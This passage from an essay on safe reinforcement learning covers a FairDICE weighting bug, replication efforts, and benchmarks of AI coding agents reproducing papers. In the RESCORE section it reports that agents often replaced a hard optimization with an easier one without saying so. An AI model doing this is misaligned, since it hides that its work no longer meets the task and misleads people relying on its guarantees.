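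FairDICE gives each recorded action $a_i$ a weight $w_i$ for how strongly the agent should imitate it. With $B$ examples in a batch, training should maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Because two lists of numbers had different shapes, the program multiplied every weight by every term:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} w_i \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j) \;=\; B\sum_{j=1}^{B} \log \pi(a_j \mid s_j)$$

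The weights average 1, so they add up to $B$ and drop out. The agent therefore copied all the recorded behaviour equally. This still produced reasonable policies, and nobody noticed. The bug even made FairDICE look robust, because a setting that controls the weights had no effect on the result. After Adema and colleagues fixed the bug, performance depended heavily on that setting, and they found no clear pattern for choosing it. The original team confirmed the mistake.

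All four replicators were students at the University of Amsterdam, which fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that graduate courses in control and robotics include replication exercises. A tabular algorithm would make a good exercise because it needs no special hardware.

The new track hasn't yet done much for safe RL. Judging by their titles, none of its 16 papers is about safe RL, and only the one on FairDICE covers an RL algorithm. Four of the 16 cover only two original papers between them, so replicators may tend to choose the same work. An organizer who wanted old regret algorithms tested would probably have to ask for them by name.

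Researchers have also had somewhere to publish negative results. The workshop series I Can't Believe It's Not Better (2024) held a workshop at that year's RL Conference on the obstacles that keep RL out of real use, and invited papers that question the optimism about RL. But a workshop paper counts for less than a conference paper in most hiring decisions, so this is a modest reward for months of work.

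### Listing every constant

After its main theorem, a paper could include a table listing everything the user has to supply, how to measure each item, and what the theorem guarantees in one worked example. For OptPess-LP on the cliff, the table would list the 38 states, four actions and 20 steps, the permitted failure probability, the cost limit, the safe policy and that policy's cost. The last line would give the wait of 18 trillion crossings. A reviewer could ask about that number, and an engineer could decide within a minute not to program the algorithm.

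The closest precedent is a table by Schoellig and colleagues of the prior knowledge that each family of methods needs, but someone using a specific algorithm can't learn from it what value to enter. No major conference appears to require such a table, so there is no direct evidence of what effect it would have.

There is evidence that missing values make papers harder to reproduce. *RESCORE* (Bhat, Wei and colleagues, 2026) screened the 100 most cited papers from each year of CDC, the control conference, between 2021 and 2025 for simulations that a program could rebuild from the text. Only 221 of the 500 papers qualified. *RESCORE* concludes that just 44.2% of the papers specify their parameters well enough, but this is too harsh, because the screening also removed papers that train neural networks, use real hardware or lack a suitable graph. Still, some papers left out values or referred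 readers elsewhere for them. Adema and colleagues had the same problem with FairDICE, whose code contained an extra term that the paper never mentioned.

A full list of constants would mostly save people wasted effort. They might even implement fewer algorithms, because some of the constants would discourage them.

### Workshops and joint teams

In July 2024, the ICML workshop *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists* brought the two groups together in Vienna for a day. The organizers described a significant gap between theoretical and experimental progress. Their call for papers asked experimenters for algorithms that work surprisingly well without a theory, and for cases where algorithms fail unexpectedly, so that theorists would learn which problems matter in practice.

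Felix Berkenkamp, who had implemented the theoretical algorithm SafeOpt on a quadrotor, helped organize the ICML workshop. Its panel included both Csaba Szepesvári, a leading theorist, and Sergey Levine, who is known for deep RL on robots. A *Second Workshop on Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists* followed at NeurIPS in December 2025.

The second edition shows that people wanted to attend, but not that anyone tested a theorem as a result. In 2024, a parallel ICML workshop was also trying to join RL with control theory. It asked authors to submit to only one of the two events, so a researcher whose work touched all three communities had to choose between them.

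Long-term collaboration has a better record, as SafeOpt and predictive filters show. Both are successes, though, and failed collaborations are harder to find. It would be useful to count how many pairs of theorists and experimenters who met at the workshops later wrote a paper together, and to check whether anyone else used the algorithms in those papers.

### Can AI agents write the missing code?

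AI coding agents are the newest remedy. They can read a paper, write a program and run it, often within an hour or two.

In PaperBench, an early test, OpenAI asked agents to replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch and graded them on thousands of small steps. The best agent at the time scored 21.0%. Eight PhD students who tried some of the same papers reached 41.4% after 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*. LLM Stats now lists a score of 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

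*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test than PaperBench, which gives partial credit. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and the agent has to reproduce one central number from each within a tolerance. Four agents tried each paper once. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers with released code, data and trained models. On papers without code, the best success rate was 15%. For comparison, *RECLAIM* cites an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code.

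The agents rarely ran out of resources. Unsuccessful runs used 29% of their computing allowance on average. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the strongest current models may well do better than 15%. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model specifically to replicate papers, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on new replication tasks. This suggests that easy progress was still possible in August 2026. 黄 (2026) reports in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that ten models did badly in October on PaperBenchX, a newer test.

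RESCORE is closer to safe RL, since Bhat and colleagues tested whether AI agents could reproduce graphs from control papers, including many on safety. An expert first spent about 20 minutes marking each paper's important equations and parameters. One agent then described the equations and the target graph, another wrote the program, and a third compared the program's graph with the published one and sent back corrections. This took 60 to 90 minutes per paper and cost about $2.50, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 hours of work for a graduate student.

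The agents tried 194 papers and declared a match for 79 (40.7%). Human experts agreed that the graph was at least nearly right for 59 of those 79. Safety papers had the highest average score of any category, at 2.36 out of 4.

The mistakes matter more here than the averages. For one paper on a safety filter for a car, the program used the wrong safety boundary. Its slope was almost correct, but it required a standstill distance of 5 metres instead of 1, so the filter intervened too much. The agents caught the error because the published graph looked different. They couldn't have caught it this way for a regret paper without experiments, which has no graph to compare against.

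The agent's most frequent failure was replacing a difficult optimization problem with an easier one. If an agent replaced OptCMDP's linear programme, which is the core of the algorithm, with a Lagrangian update without saying so, the program would run faster and still learn sensibly, but it would lose OptCMDP's strict guarantee. Bhat and colleagues used GPT-5.2, and later models may make such substitutions less often, but someone who knows the proof should still check the code.

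Neither test covers papers that contain only theory, because such papers have no result to reproduce. A hackathon in summer 2026 came closer to covering them. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to use coding agents to reproduce any paper from the conference, and offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 who asked. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 and found at least one false or disputed claim in 23%.

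The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code used a different loss function from its theory. Some counterexamples appeared only late in a run, so short experiments had missed them. Short tests of regret bounds could miss errors for the same reason, since a bound may be vacuous for the first 10,000 episodes. People who reviewed the supposed refutations found that some of them were wrong.

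Nobody appears to have organized such an effort for the regret algorithms in safe RL. It would be cheap to try.

### What cheap code can't supply

An agent can write a program that takes the smoothness constant as an input, but it can't determine the constant's true value. It could estimate the value from measurements, and the program would then run normally even if the estimate were wrong.

In the earlier example of tuning a controller, a setting gave a result of 10 with an error of at most 1, and the minimum was 4. If performance changes by at most 50 per unit, the program may test settings within 0.1 of the first. Suppose the agent instead uses a limit of 30 per unit because that was the steepest change in 20 past tests. The program now allows settings up to 0.167 away. If performance actually falls by 50 per unit, a setting 0.15 away could score as low as 1.5, far below the minimum. A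 code review would not reveal the problem because the code has no bug.

Finding a safe starting policy raises the same difficulty. An agent can train one in a simulator, but only if the simulator resembles the machine. Trying policies on the machine itself creates the risk that the guarantee was supposed to remove. No matter how capable the agent is, it can't tell which policies are safe without outside information.

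AI agents would save more labour when the information needed for a model already exists. A manufacturer may have manuals, test recordings and an old controller, and an agent could turn these into a model much faster than an engineer could. For a simulated robot, the physics engine's files contain the masses and the equations of motion. An agent could extract them, train a backup policy and build a safety filter for each benchmark task, which might remove the weeks of work that make filters unattractive as baselines. For a real robot, someone would still have to find out how slippery the floor gets.

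### Would the pile of untested algorithms shrink?

Experience in other sciences suggests that it might not. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research.

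Codreanu told Gamble in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that ideas now arrive faster than scientists can test them. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and Codreanu and colleagues didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good.

The same thing could happen in safe RL even if AI helped theorists and testers equally. Suppose theorists publish ten new algorithms a month and other people test three, so the number of untested algorithms grows by seven. If AI triples both rates, the backlog grows by 21 a month. To stop it from growing, people would have to test 30 algorithms a month, ten times as many as before. Theory conferences already have more submissions than they can comfortably handle, which is why STOC now limits each author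 to five submissions.

Safe RL has an advantage over chemistry or medicine. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can test a hypothesis without leaving the computer, although they still need computing power, good data and good benchmarks. Small grids need very little of any of these, so the backlog of tabular algorithms could shrink quickly if somebody wanted it to. Algorithms for real machines would still have to wait for a laboratory, as new drugs do.

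### What OptCMDP would have needed in 2020

OptCMDP is a good candidate for a counterfactual because its guarantee was strong for its time and Efroni and colleagues published it without an experiment. The estimates below are rough.

**Writing the code** for OptCMDP would have taken a graduate student perhaps 10 to 20 hours, if it is about as hard to program as the algorithms in RESCORE's control papers. The program needs a table of counts, a formula for the error bars and a call to a standard solver. In late 2026 an agent could probably write a first version for a few dollars.

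Checking the program takes more thought because there is no published learning curve to compare it with, but the theory offers three other checks. First, given the true probabilities and no error bars, the program should find the coin toss between the two routes along the cliff. Second, during learning, its predicted reward should never be lower than the true optimum as long as the error bars contain the true values. Third, in repeated runs, the true values should fall outside the error bars no more often than the theorem allows. An agent could write all three checks, but someone has to think to ask for them.

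**A suitable benchmark** would have taken another day or two to build. The existing safety grids had up to 100 cells, too many for the bound to become informative in a run of normal length. On the ten-state grid described earlier, with three possible next states for each move, the bound drops below the worst possible regret after about 10,000 episodes and to a tenth of that regret after about 390,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The linear programme has 4,000 unknowns. If the solver takes a tenth of a second per episode, the shorter run takes 17 minutes and the longer one 11 hours. The same solver can compute the exact optimum from the true probabilities, so measuring regret needs hardly any extra code.

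**A scalable variant** would have required a research project. Somebody would have had to replace the table with neural networks, the error bars with the disagreement between those networks, and the linear programme with many small updates to the policy. Each replacement would have invalidated a step in the proof. If the updates relied on an adjustable weight on cost, they could also have brought back the swings that OptCMDP avoided.

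The group at ETH Zurich made similar replacements in ActSafe and SOOPER, which appeared in 2025 and 2026. They also had to replace OptCMDP's optimism about cost with pessimism, because optimism can lead a real robot to try dangerous actions to learn their effects. In a simulator, where unsafe actions do no harm, a scaled-up OptCMDP would have had to compete with Lagrangian methods that were already in the libraries.

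AI may eventually make inventing a good variant easier too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, describes the trend. But inventing a good variant is harder than programming a known algorithm, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence.

A week's work in 2020 could have given OptCMDP a tested program and a small benchmark. That probably would not have put it in OmniSafe or on a robot, but it could have made OptCMDP a standard comparison for other theorists. Müller and colleagues might then have run it on their five-state problem in 2024, which would have shown what is lost by using damping to avoid the linear programme.
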